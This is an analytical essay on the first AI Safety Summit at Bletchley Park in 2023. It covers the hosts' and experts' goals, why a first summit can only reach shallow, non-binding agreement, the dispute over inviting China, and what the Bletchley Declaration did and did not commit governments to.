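# What a First International AI Safety Summit Can Realistically Achieve

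## What governments and experts wanted from the first summit

The AI Safety Summit was the first global summit on AI safety, and it focused on the risks of the most capable AI systems. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Governments met AI companies, academics and civil society groups there, and the hosts planned for only about 100 participants.

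At a first summit, governments can try to agree on what the dangers are and when to meet again. They can also pursue more ambitious goals, such as model rules for national law, a new international body, or a treaty. Before Bletchley, officials and outside experts disagreed about how much of this a single meeting could achieve. They wrote down their hopes in advance, so we can check the results against them.

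### Frontier AI and the two chosen risks

The summit's subject was "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, while developers build narrow AI for one task or a small set of tasks. The summit's scope could also include a few narrow systems that might have dangerous capabilities.

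This definition has no fixed threshold. A model that counts as frontier AI one year drops out of the category when better ones overtake it, and the officials said they were still working out where the frontier lay. The definition is good enough for a conversation among governments, but legislators would need a firmer one that companies could check their models against.

The hosts picked two of the many harms that people associate with AI, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that someone with bad intentions uses an AI system to help with, for example, a biological attack, a cyberattack or an attempt to disrupt critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that an advanced system becomes dangerous because it does not do what its makers intended, even if nobody means harm. Officials wrote that people would want to align such systems with their values and intentions, but did not spell out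 what would go wrong. Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, was plainer a week before the summit, when he warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that humanity "could lose control of AI completely". He called this an extreme and very unlikely case, added that some experts think it will never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it.

The hosts left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. Sceptics objected that the focus on extreme risks drew attention away from these issues.

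### Declarations and binding agreements

A text that governments sign at a summit may or may not create legal duties, and its title is a poor guide to whether it does. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four conditions for a treaty in the broad sense. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties. They must be states, or international organisations with the power to make treaties. International law must govern the text, and it must be in writing.

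Governments often call a text a "declaration" to show that they want to state aspirations without taking on binding duties, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, because both governments meant it to bind them. Sunak wanted the Bletchley summit to produce a non-binding declaration like Rio's.

In practice, declarations and treaties differ mostly in what governments must do at home. States do not sign and ratify declarations, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*; officials draft them and a conference approves them. A treaty on a serious matter normally requires ratification, the step by which a state formally consents to be bound, and in many countries that means a vote in the legislature. Ministers can therefore finish a declaration at the summit itself, but for most treaties they could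 at best finish the text there.

We can infer little about how much a government intends to do from its choice of a declaration alone, because governments use non-binding agreements all the time, for both important and trivial matters. Mathias Forteau, who is studying such texts for the UN's International Law Commission, collected the views of states in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025). Most of the delegations that commented thought the subject important because non-binding agreements are growing in number, and some described flexibility and informality as the agreements' core value.

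### What Britain asked for

The British government's early statements about the summit were more ambitious than its later ones. On 7 June 2023, it announced in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that countries, companies and researchers would meet to "agree safety measures". Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak compared the summit to COP, the yearly UN climate conference, and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

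On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them;
2. a "forward process" for international collaboration on safety, including ways to support national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, among them the evaluation of what models can do and new standards to support governance;
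5. a showcase of how safe development would let people everywhere use AI for good.

Under the first two items on the list, governments would agree on a description of the problem and on a way to keep working on it. The other items cover companies, research and the benefits of AI. The list does not include a regulator, a treaty or a new international body. The government came closest with its phrase about supporting "frameworks", which could just as easily mean existing ones. It promised "practical next steps" and a roadmap for longer-term action, but did not specify what that action should lead to.

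Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, was also unenthusiastic about a new institution. After The Guardian saw a draft agenda that raised the idea of an "AI Safety Institute" for international work on frontier models, he wrote on X that most countries would want to develop their own capabilities, the technology news site DIGIT reported.

By 26 October Sunak had narrowed his diplomatic requests to two: the first international statement on the nature of the risks, and a report on the state of AI science by a global expert panel, with members nominated by the participating countries and organisations. He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. At home he would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and he would not "rush to regulate". He argued that countries cannot hope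 to address the risks together until they share an understanding of them, and that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand.

The summit's goals narrowed after June, but less than the speeches suggest. Below its headline, the June announcement promised only that countries would consider the risks, discuss how to reduce them and work on a shared approach.

### What outside experts asked for

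Between the June announcement and the September objectives, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, held a small expert workshop, without government involvement, on what the summit might be for. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim sorted the suggestions into six possible outcomes. They state that their account is not a consensus statement. It is their summary of ideas that attendees considered valuable, and it does not rank them or estimate how likely each was.

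Half of the outcomes depended on governments. They could sign shared commitments and statements, with the modest baseline of acknowledging that extreme safety risks are a global priority. They could take the first steps toward new international institutions, which might host research, build expert consensus, set standards, audit models or help states reach further agreements. They could also commit to annual summits, perhaps with expert working groups in between.

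Another outcome concerned Britain itself, which could use the occasion to promote its own AI policies abroad, including a system for evaluating models and plans for licensing. AI companies could make joint promises that commercial pressure would otherwise prevent, for instance to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, or to pause development if a model gave certain results in testing. Finally, the event could simply teach people something. Demonstrations, discussions and press coverage could raise awareness of the risks among officials, in industry and among the public. (Several attendees also saw a rare chance to bring China into the discussion; one did not want China invited.)

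Britain's September list had counterparts to the statement, the further meetings, the company measures and the better understanding, but not to the new institutions. Even the workshop's version of that last goal was undemanding, since a promise to keep discussing possible institutions would have counted.

A week before the summit, Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, predicted in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) that the meeting would not deliver a new international regulatory framework. It gave several reasons. AI was developing faster than experts had expected, and much faster than regulation. The United States and China were competing over it. Private companies were doing most of the work, unlike with nuclear power or space, so any rules would have to bind them and draw on their knowledge. And the international institutions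 founded after 1945 were already struggling with older problems such as conflict and climate change.

As a prediction this was safe. The hosts had published their objectives seven weeks earlier, and a regulatory framework was not among them. The more useful part is the list of things that Chatham House would count as success:

- governments come to a shared international understanding of the major risks;
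- the summit and Britain's new institute offer ways to fill the gaps in what governments know about AI;
- a process begins in which countries of the Global South, and others without much AI capacity, have a proper voice;
- the momentum lasts beyond the event, and another AI power, or a partnership with countries that lack their own AI capacity, agrees to host the next summit.

Only the question of a next host has a yes or no answer. A "shared understanding" could mean a paragraph that every delegation accepts, or that ministers in thirty capitals now expect the same dangers and plan for them. Chatham House did not say which it would accept. It suggested that Britain's institute might one day lead to something like the IPCC, and noted critics' complaints that the IPCC is slow and its findings are non-binding.

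Other organisations thought these aims too low. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, had organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. Six days after Britain published its objectives, the institute sent Sunak a draft declaration. The draft, included in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), would have committed governments to meet every six months, spend more public money on safety research, and adopt national strategies that included mandatory independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release. It would also have set up a working group to draft a blueprint for a new global agency. The institute wanted the blueprint ready for discussion at the next summit, which it proposed holding in May 2024.

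The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, took a middle position. Its *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* urged governments to move from broad company promises towards enforcement. Companies would make commitments detailed enough for outsiders to check. Governments would promise to require AI companies to report on their work, and to have regulation in place by a set date, such as the end of 2024. CLTR conceded that governments might not be ready by November to commit to specific regulatory mechanisms.

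Neither organisation expected a treaty at Bletchley, and the Future of Life Institute itself proposed a non-binding declaration. Both disagreed with Sunak's view that governments should understand the technology before legislating. The Future of Life Institute told governments not to let the apparent complexity of AI hold them back, since many useful precautions do not depend on the details of the technology. CLTR argued that governments could introduce reporting duties straight away while they worked out the rest of the regulation. This is a good reply to Sunak on reporting, because a duty to report would itself help governments learn what companies are building. It is weaker for audits that can block a release, because an auditor has to know what result should count as a failure, and in 2023 governments had not agreed on that.

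### The later meetings

Governments kept meeting after the first summit. Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second (UK government, *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*), in the month the Future of Life Institute had proposed. France hosted the next one, for which the institute prepared a new set of requests (Bello, 2024, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*). India followed in February 2026 (Rediff, 2026, *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva*), and there the Swiss president offered Geneva as the next host (digitalswitzerland, *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*). The Swiss government has since set the date (BAKOM, 2026, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*), and Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

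| Meeting | Place | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 |
| AI Action Summit | Paris | 10–11 February 2025 |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 |
| Geneva AI Summit (planned) | Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 |

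## What limits the agreement a first summit can reach

### Preparation time

Britain announced the summit on 7 June 2023 and opened it on 1 November, just under five months later. The government took months to announce a date and a place, and the defence think tank RUSI described the organisers as under "enormous time pressure" in *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched formal talks only in early September, around the time the government published its objectives. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on a draft communiqué dated 16 October, whose wording officials hoped to settle by 25 October. That gave governments about seven weeks from the start of formal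 talks to negotiate a text, and nine days to finish that draft.

In seven weeks, officials could write down what their governments already thought, but they could hardly have designed testing rules, let alone cleared them with the relevant ministries in 28 countries. The rush also affected who came. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray, fellows of the Atlantic Council, complained in the University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) that participants from outside government learned of their places a month or less ahead. A British visa took three weeks on average, and people from poorer countries often had trouble paying for the journey. European and American research institutions were heavily represented on the guest list.

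A host can fix this by choosing a later date. Britain had a reason not to wait, since people expected considerably more powerful models in 2024. The other limits would have applied whenever the summit was held.

### What delegates may sign

A delegate can agree only to what their government has authorised. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign a treaty on their own authority, but almost anyone else needs a document called "full powers". A junior minister can sign a declaration without that document, but still needs instructions from their government.

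The Independent reported that Downing Street let each country choose its own representative. Their ranks varied considerably. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and its commerce secretary. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister for communications, according to its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023).

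A vice minister from a technology ministry can endorse a statement on AI risks that diplomats have cleared beforehand. Other ministries usually handle export controls and weapons, and a delegate cannot trade concessions on them without new instructions. In a column for UKTN, *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety*, the Labour MP Darren Jones predicted that military AI would drop off the agenda if China came, and that discussion of it would be inconclusive if China stayed away. He was roughly right, since military use was not the main subject on either day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

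### Drafting by consensus

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's statement on AI risks, "was signed by every single nation represented at this summit." Its drafters needed the consent of 28 countries and the European Union, and any of them could withhold it over a single sentence.

We can see a little of the effect by comparing the October draft with the published text. The draft said AI "must" be designed and used in a safe and human-centric way, while the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says it "should" be. Nobody has said who asked for the change, and a single verb is weak evidence, but diplomats usually soften texts this way.

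Governments also protect the laws they already have or are about to pass. The European Commission wanted any common approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation, Milligan and Deutsch reported, and the EU was still negotiating that legislation at the time. An international text is likely to be general if it has to satisfy both governments with a bill in progress, which will resist anything that contradicts it, and governments without one, which will resist a text that presupposes such a law.

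The need for consensus also affects which subjects a summit takes up. Hall and Ray suspected that vague long-term risks made it easier to bring 27 countries together than current disputes over disinformation or copyright would have. If they were right, the hosts' focus on extreme risks helped produce an agreement, whether or not those risks deserved priority.

Participants also suggested more ambitious ideas: turning voluntary commitments into law, presuming some models dangerous until proven safe, and having governments test models early in training. Britain recorded these in its Chair's Summary, which it issued in its own name, so no other government had to accept the wording. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits.

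### Legislatures at home

Even if the delegates had agreed on a treaty, most of them would have had to get it ratified at home. This would have been hardest in the United States, where the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. In November 2023 the Democrats and their allies held 51 of the 100 seats, so with every senator voting they would have needed at least 16 Republicans.

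American presidents can avoid a Senate vote by acting alone, as Joe Biden did when he signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. But Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next president can usually drop a promise made without the Senate, and other governments know this when they decide what to offer in return.

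### Rival forums

Bletchley was one of several places where governments were discussing AI that autumn. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had its own "Hiroshima Process" under Japan's presidency. Its leaders issued a statement on 30 October (listed in *G7 Hiroshima Summit and Related Meetings*, Embassy of Japan in the UK, 2023), together with guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The United Nations had launched an advisory body on AI a few days earlier. The OECD was about to review its 2019 AI principles, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights.

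All this work reduced the pressure on Bletchley. European governments that wanted a treaty were already negotiating one, and G7 governments that wanted a code for companies had just approved one. The work also gave governments an alternative if they disliked what the summit was producing. The legal scholars Shaffer and Pollack had described the general problem long before in *Hard v. Soft Law*. They argue that international agreements often work against each other, and object that most writers treat binding and non-binding texts only as alternatives or complements.

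Bletchley's main advantage over rival forums was its membership, which included China. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. It belongs to the UN, but Garfinkel and Heim thought the UN's structure might make progress difficult.

### A technology that companies build

Sunak said in his closing speech that, until the summit, only the companies building new models had tested their safety. A minister could promise that the government would try to test models, but could promise that a company would submit to testing only with a law or the company's consent.

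On the second day Britain sought agreement and included the companies in the talks. The result was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on behalf of ten countries, the EU and ten firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is more specific than the Declaration, saying that tests should cover potentially harmful capabilities and take place before and after release. But its commitments are still heavily qualified. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and will share results where they can do so safely.

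Hall and Ray had mixed feelings about the companies' presence. They thought no rules would work without industry leaders' support, but also that those leaders were steering the agenda towards remote risks and away from current ones.

### Why states choose texts that do not bind

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000) that states often prefer non-binding texts, and for good reasons. Such a text therefore does not necessarily mean that negotiators failed.

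"Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" describes agreements along three dimensions: how far the text legally obliges its parties, how precise it is, and how much power it gives a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. "Hard" law is high on all three. Negotiators make an agreement "softer" by relaxing one or more of them, so softness is a matter of degree. For example, a vague treaty with no court to interpret it is softer than a precise treaty with one. The Bletchley Declaration is near the soft end on every dimension, and the testing statement differs from it mainly in being more precise.

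In this account, states can conclude soft agreements faster and with less effort, and they give up less sovereignty. States that want different things can also compromise more easily, because each can accept loose wording that it would reject if a court might later enforce it. A state that does not know how a rule will affect it also runs less risk by accepting a flexible one.

The point about uncertainty applies to frontier AI more than to most subjects. In 2023 no government could predict what the next generation of models would be able to do. A binding rule written that November might have set the wrong limits, and treaties are slow to amend.

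Promises made in soft law are less credible than those made in hard law, as Ku and Diehl (2009) note in *International Law* when summarizing Abbott and Snidal's case. A state that breaks a treaty risks its reputation and may face legal claims, but it can excuse ignoring a declaration by saying that circumstances have changed. Credibility matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to hold back its own AI companies, because it would want to be sure that its rivals were holding back too.

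### Why good compliance can mean low demands

If every government keeps the promises it made at a summit, that may only mean the promises were easy.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), against scholars they called the "managerial school". The managerialists had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that diplomats should spend less effort on enforcement and more on clear wording, technical help and openness. Downs and colleagues accepted most of the findings but rejected this conclusion.

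A high rate of treaty compliance may partly reflect how little the treaties require. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States also tend to choose agreements they can keep, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

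To interpret a treaty's compliance record, we need to know how much the treaty demanded. Downs and colleagues use the term *depth* for the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no depth, since it requires only what they would have done anyway.

They then use an example about tariffs to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Without a treaty, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains even more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat to suspend the treaty after a violation. With the numbers they chose, the threat of a two-period suspension can sustain a cut of 5 per cent,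 and even the threat of permanent suspension can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

The history that Downs and colleagues review mostly fits their theory. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number and let both sides add missiles on submarines. The second, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. As governments made deeper cuts in trade barriers over time, they also made it easier to punish violators. There was serious cheating on the demanding Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars. The Japanese battleship *Yamato*, for example, was 95 per cent heavier than announced. The nuclear and conventional arms cuts at the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well, because they were deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was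 collapsing, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the treaties.

They also admit that their argument fails if most international problems are not of this kind. In what game theorists call coordination problems, such as agreeing which side of the road to drive on, nobody gains by cheating. Frontier AI has problems of both sorts. Governments that want a common method for testing models mostly have a coordination problem, and can solve it without punishments. A limit on how capable a company may make its models is closer to the tariff case. Each government would like the others to observe the limit, but the stricter it is, the more a government could gain by quietly letting its own companies exceed it.

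The promises at Bletchley were shallow by this measure. Sunak had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute a week before the summit, and the British and American governments would almost certainly have tested models without the second-day statement. Some of the other signatories may have moved faster because of it. Even if governments kept those promises, we would learn little about whether they would keep harder ones.

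### Strict rules or many signatories

A negotiator can get a stronger agreement by leaving out the states that want the weakest terms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the world's AI development those states account for.

In a simple model, ten states negotiate rules for frontier AI. Each has a maximum strictness it will accept, from 1 for the most reluctant state to 10 for the keenest. They draft by consensus, so a text can be only as strict as its most reluctant signatory allows. We measure a text's effect as its strictness multiplied by the signatories' combined percentage share of frontier AI development. The most reluctant state holds *s* per cent, and the other nine split the rest equally, so each holds (100 − *s*)/9 per cent.

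If all ten sign, the strictness is 1, the share is 100, and the effect is 100.

Now leave out the most reluctant state. A text of strictness *k* attracts every state whose maximum is *k* or higher, which makes 11 − *k* states. Its effect is

*k* × (11 − *k*) × (100 − *s*)/9.

The product *k* × (11 − *k*) is largest at 30, with either six states at strictness 5 or five states at strictness 6. The coalition can therefore achieve at most 30 × (100 − *s*)/9, which equals 100 when *s* is 70. Below that share, the coalition does better without the reluctant state, and above it everyone should sign the weak text.

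The 70 per cent threshold is surprisingly high, and it applies only if the coalition also leaves out several moderately willing states. If the other nine states stay together, they can agree on strictness 2 at most, and leaving out the most reluctant state is worthwhile only if that state holds less than half of frontier AI.

The states can also sign two texts. All ten accept the weak one, and the five keenest add a second text of strictness 6 among themselves. Each of those five moves from strictness 1 to 6, so the total effect is 100 + 25 × (100 − *s*)/9. In the example, this is greater than the effect of either text alone as long as the reluctant state's share, *s*, is below 100.

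| Share of the most reluctant state | All ten sign one text | Best coalition without it | Two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 300 | 350 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 | 267 |
| 70% | 100 | 100 | 183 |
| 85% | 100 | 50 | 142 |

The model treats the shares as fixed, but companies might move their work to states with looser rules. If the reluctant state starts with 40 per cent and strict rules elsewhere drive its share up to 70, the coalition loses its whole advantage. The model also leaves out later rounds. A state that signs a weak text now may accept a stricter one in five years, but if left out, it may be less willing to join rules that others wrote without it. But a small group with working rules might attract new members.

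Multiplying strictness by share is questionable because it treats rules that cover half of all development at strictness 2 as equal to rules that cover all of it at strictness 1. This may be roughly right for ordinary harms, but if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the uncovered half matters far more than the formula allows. The model also assumes that every signatory keeps its word, which Downs and colleagues would doubt once the rules become strict.

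### Whether to invite China

The trade-off arose in 2023 over whether to invite China. Sunak had at first spoken of a summit for "like-minded" countries. By August Britain was keen to include China, but Japan objected that it was too early to bring China into top-level talks before the G7 had agreed a position, and suggested other meetings, including one for G7 leaders only. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei first reported the dispute. The Chinese state-run Global Times repeated the report in *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), and included a Chinese academic's theory that Japan wanted to be Asia's only voice on AI.

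In Britain, the opposition to inviting China came from Sunak's own party. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep any agreement made at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that engaging with China made Britain look weak. Bob Seely, another critic of Beijing, disagreed with them. He accepted that China might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but did not want to shut it out before talks had started.

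Sunak answered that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Garfinkel and Heim, drawing on their workshop, made a fuller case for inviting China. If China did not adopt responsible policies, it could endanger every other state, and export controls on chips would probably only delay its most dangerous models. China was also more likely to accept rules it had helped write, and its policy would become harder to influence as its own regulations took shape. They also warned that other participants might lose enthusiasm, disagreement would increase, and people might speak less freely about some subjects in front of Chinese officials.

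China also had doubts. In October, a day after the United States tightened export controls on advanced AI chips, President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) warned two days before the summit that Beijing might still withdraw. In *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), the state-run China Daily had also objected to anything less than full Chinese participation.

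Truss's argument about trust works well against a deep agreement with China that nobody can enforce, but much less well against a declaration, which gave China almost nothing to violate. The risk of leaking technology was also small, since Britain's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the talks would cover safety and not innovations, which Britain would share only with allies. The worry about candour was better founded, and the hosts dealt with it by dividing the meeting.

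China attended, and Wu spoke at the opening session. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the Chinese delegation asked there for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI. China then signed the Declaration with everyone else.

Reports conflict on whether China attended the second day. Quartz wrote that it did not. China's science ministry said that Wu attended a ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), although he appeared in neither the public handshakes nor the group photograph. The British government would not comment. Hall and Ray also placed Wu in closed government meetings that day.

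The programme probably explains the confusion. The UK government had planned two parallel meetings for 2 November. In one, Sunak would lead a small group of governments, companies and experts. In the other, Donelan would meet her foreign counterparts to agree on next steps. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), the expected guests in Sunak's group included the United States, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. Wu most likely attended the ministers' meeting, not Sunak's. So only part of the second day was limited to a smaller group.

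The testing statement came from Sunak's part of the day, and China did not sign it. China's ministry declined to tell Reuters why, and we do not know whether Britain asked China to join. The text refers to cooperation among governments "with aligned interests", and all ten companies were Western.

Britain therefore ended up with something like the two texts in the invented example, a weak one for everybody and a more specific one for a group that trusted each other. The comparison is loose, because China was not obviously the most reluctant state at Bletchley. It already had detailed AI regulations when the United States had no comprehensive AI law. And the United States, home to eight of the ten companies behind the testing statement, rather than China, came closest to holding a share of frontier AI so large that no coalition could do without it.

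Inviting China did Sunak little harm in the end. Musk called its involvement "essential", and Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that the prime minister had survived the controversy. The division between the two groups lasted. The same ten countries and the EU took the testing work further at Seoul in May 2024, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

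## A joint declaration of risks

Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's first day, so delegates endorsed a text that officials had already finished. The declaration gave Sunak the international statement on risks that he had asked for a week earlier. According to the UK government, New Zealand joined the original 28 countries and the EU in October 2024.

Nine of the original countries did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where much of the earlier diplomacy on AI took place. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them as China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

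### What the governments signed

Much of the Declaration concerns AI in general, and most of what was new is in the paragraph on frontier AI. There, the signatories traced the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the two risks the hosts had picked for the summit. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying disinformation. They wrote that these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which are therefore hard to predict.

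The declaration's strongest sentence refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia all accepted the word "catastrophic". But the sentence gives no probability or date, so a government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and another that put it at one in a million could both sign it. CSIS notes that delegates were fairly relaxed about the models of the day, which the summit's account described as "relatively easily controlled".

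The declaration also warned of "intentional misuse" without saying who might misuse AI, so American and Chinese officials could both endorse the warning. According to CSIS, the discussion of cyberattacks at Bletchley seemed to cover only non-state actors, while many people in Washington worry about the Chinese government.

The Declaration then sets a two-part agenda. First, governments would identify the risks that concern them all and build a scientific understanding of those risks. Second, each would develop its own "risk-based policies", which could include more openness from developers, better ways to evaluate models, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside government. They would collaborate on these policies "as appropriate" and accept that national approaches may differ. The signatories also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety.

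The declaration sets no deadline for any of this, and the only date in it is 2024, when the governments expected to meet again. It does not require any government to test a model or pass a law. It sets no capability threshold above which a developer must report, pause or stop, and it creates no body to monitor compliance. The signatories say developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times, including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

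The UK government (2023) announced in its press release that the agreement was "establishing a shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks, but the Declaration lists building a shared understanding as future work. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to political agreement that the problem exists, which Bletchley produced, and the second refers to knowledge of how large the problem is.

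### What such a text can do

The Bletchley Declaration imposes no duties, but it puts governments' positions on record. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, welcomed it in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) because it showed an international consensus that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The record mattered most in China's case. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* argues that China's endorsement gave the two sides a common language for discussing shared interests. That language is limited, and doesn't specify who might misuse AI, for example, but a Western diplomat can now raise loss of control with a Chinese counterpart without first establishing that it is a legitimate subject.

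Officials can also cite a declaration at home. In a press release, Australia's industry minister presented the Bletchley signature as a commitment to develop AI with "the right guardrails" (Husic, in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*). The declaration Australia signed at Seoul six months later is better evidence than a press release. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions. They do not promise that every signatory will found an institute.

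Australians nevertheless treated it as a promise, which was more than the leaders had written. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) complained that Australia was the only signatory that had yet to meet its commitments. When the government finally announced an institute, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that Australia had committed to one at Seoul and was now delivering it, according to a government transcript. We cannot know whether Australia would have founded the institute anyway, but a campaigner used the text to press the government and a minister used it to justify the decision.

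Later negotiators can also reuse the wording. In the UK government's testing statement from the second day at Bletchley, governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a close but weaker variant, in which they referred only to "promoting" such evaluations. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia were among the countries accepting the language for the first time.

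The Declaration may have influenced a treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI and human rights in May 2024, and the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political statements that inspired the negotiations. The influence was probably slight. The report does not identify which elements the negotiators used, and the same list includes statements by the G7 and by the Council's own leaders. The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, which had adopted it a week after Bletchley.

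### The dispute over "safety"

Critics had objected to the summit's focus long before they could read the Declaration. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, made the most careful case. "Safety" had no settled meaning in AI, wrote Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, and they sorted the possible harms into four kinds:

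- accidents, such as hiring software that discriminates;
- misuse, such as using chatbots to produce misinformation;
- harm done in building the systems, for example through poor working conditions or damage to the environment;
- changes to society as a whole, such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies.

Davies and Birtwistle wanted governments to use "safety" as broadly for AI as people do for medicines, food and air travel. They argued that defining it by extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international governance. They also doubted that capability was the right criterion, because a model far behind the frontier can do harm when somebody uses it in a new setting without testing it there.

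On the summit's first day, twelve organisations and experts repeated the complaint in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They wanted governments first to enforce existing laws, then to add mandatory independent testing, legal liability and new powers for regulators. One signatory, the think tank CLTR, had itself pressed for rules on frontier AI, so the two camps overlapped more than they appeared to in public. Kamala Harris took up the criticism in a speech at the American embassy the same day. She described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

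The UK government's introduction to the summit defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic ones. The government replied to critics only that other forums already covered bias and misinformation.

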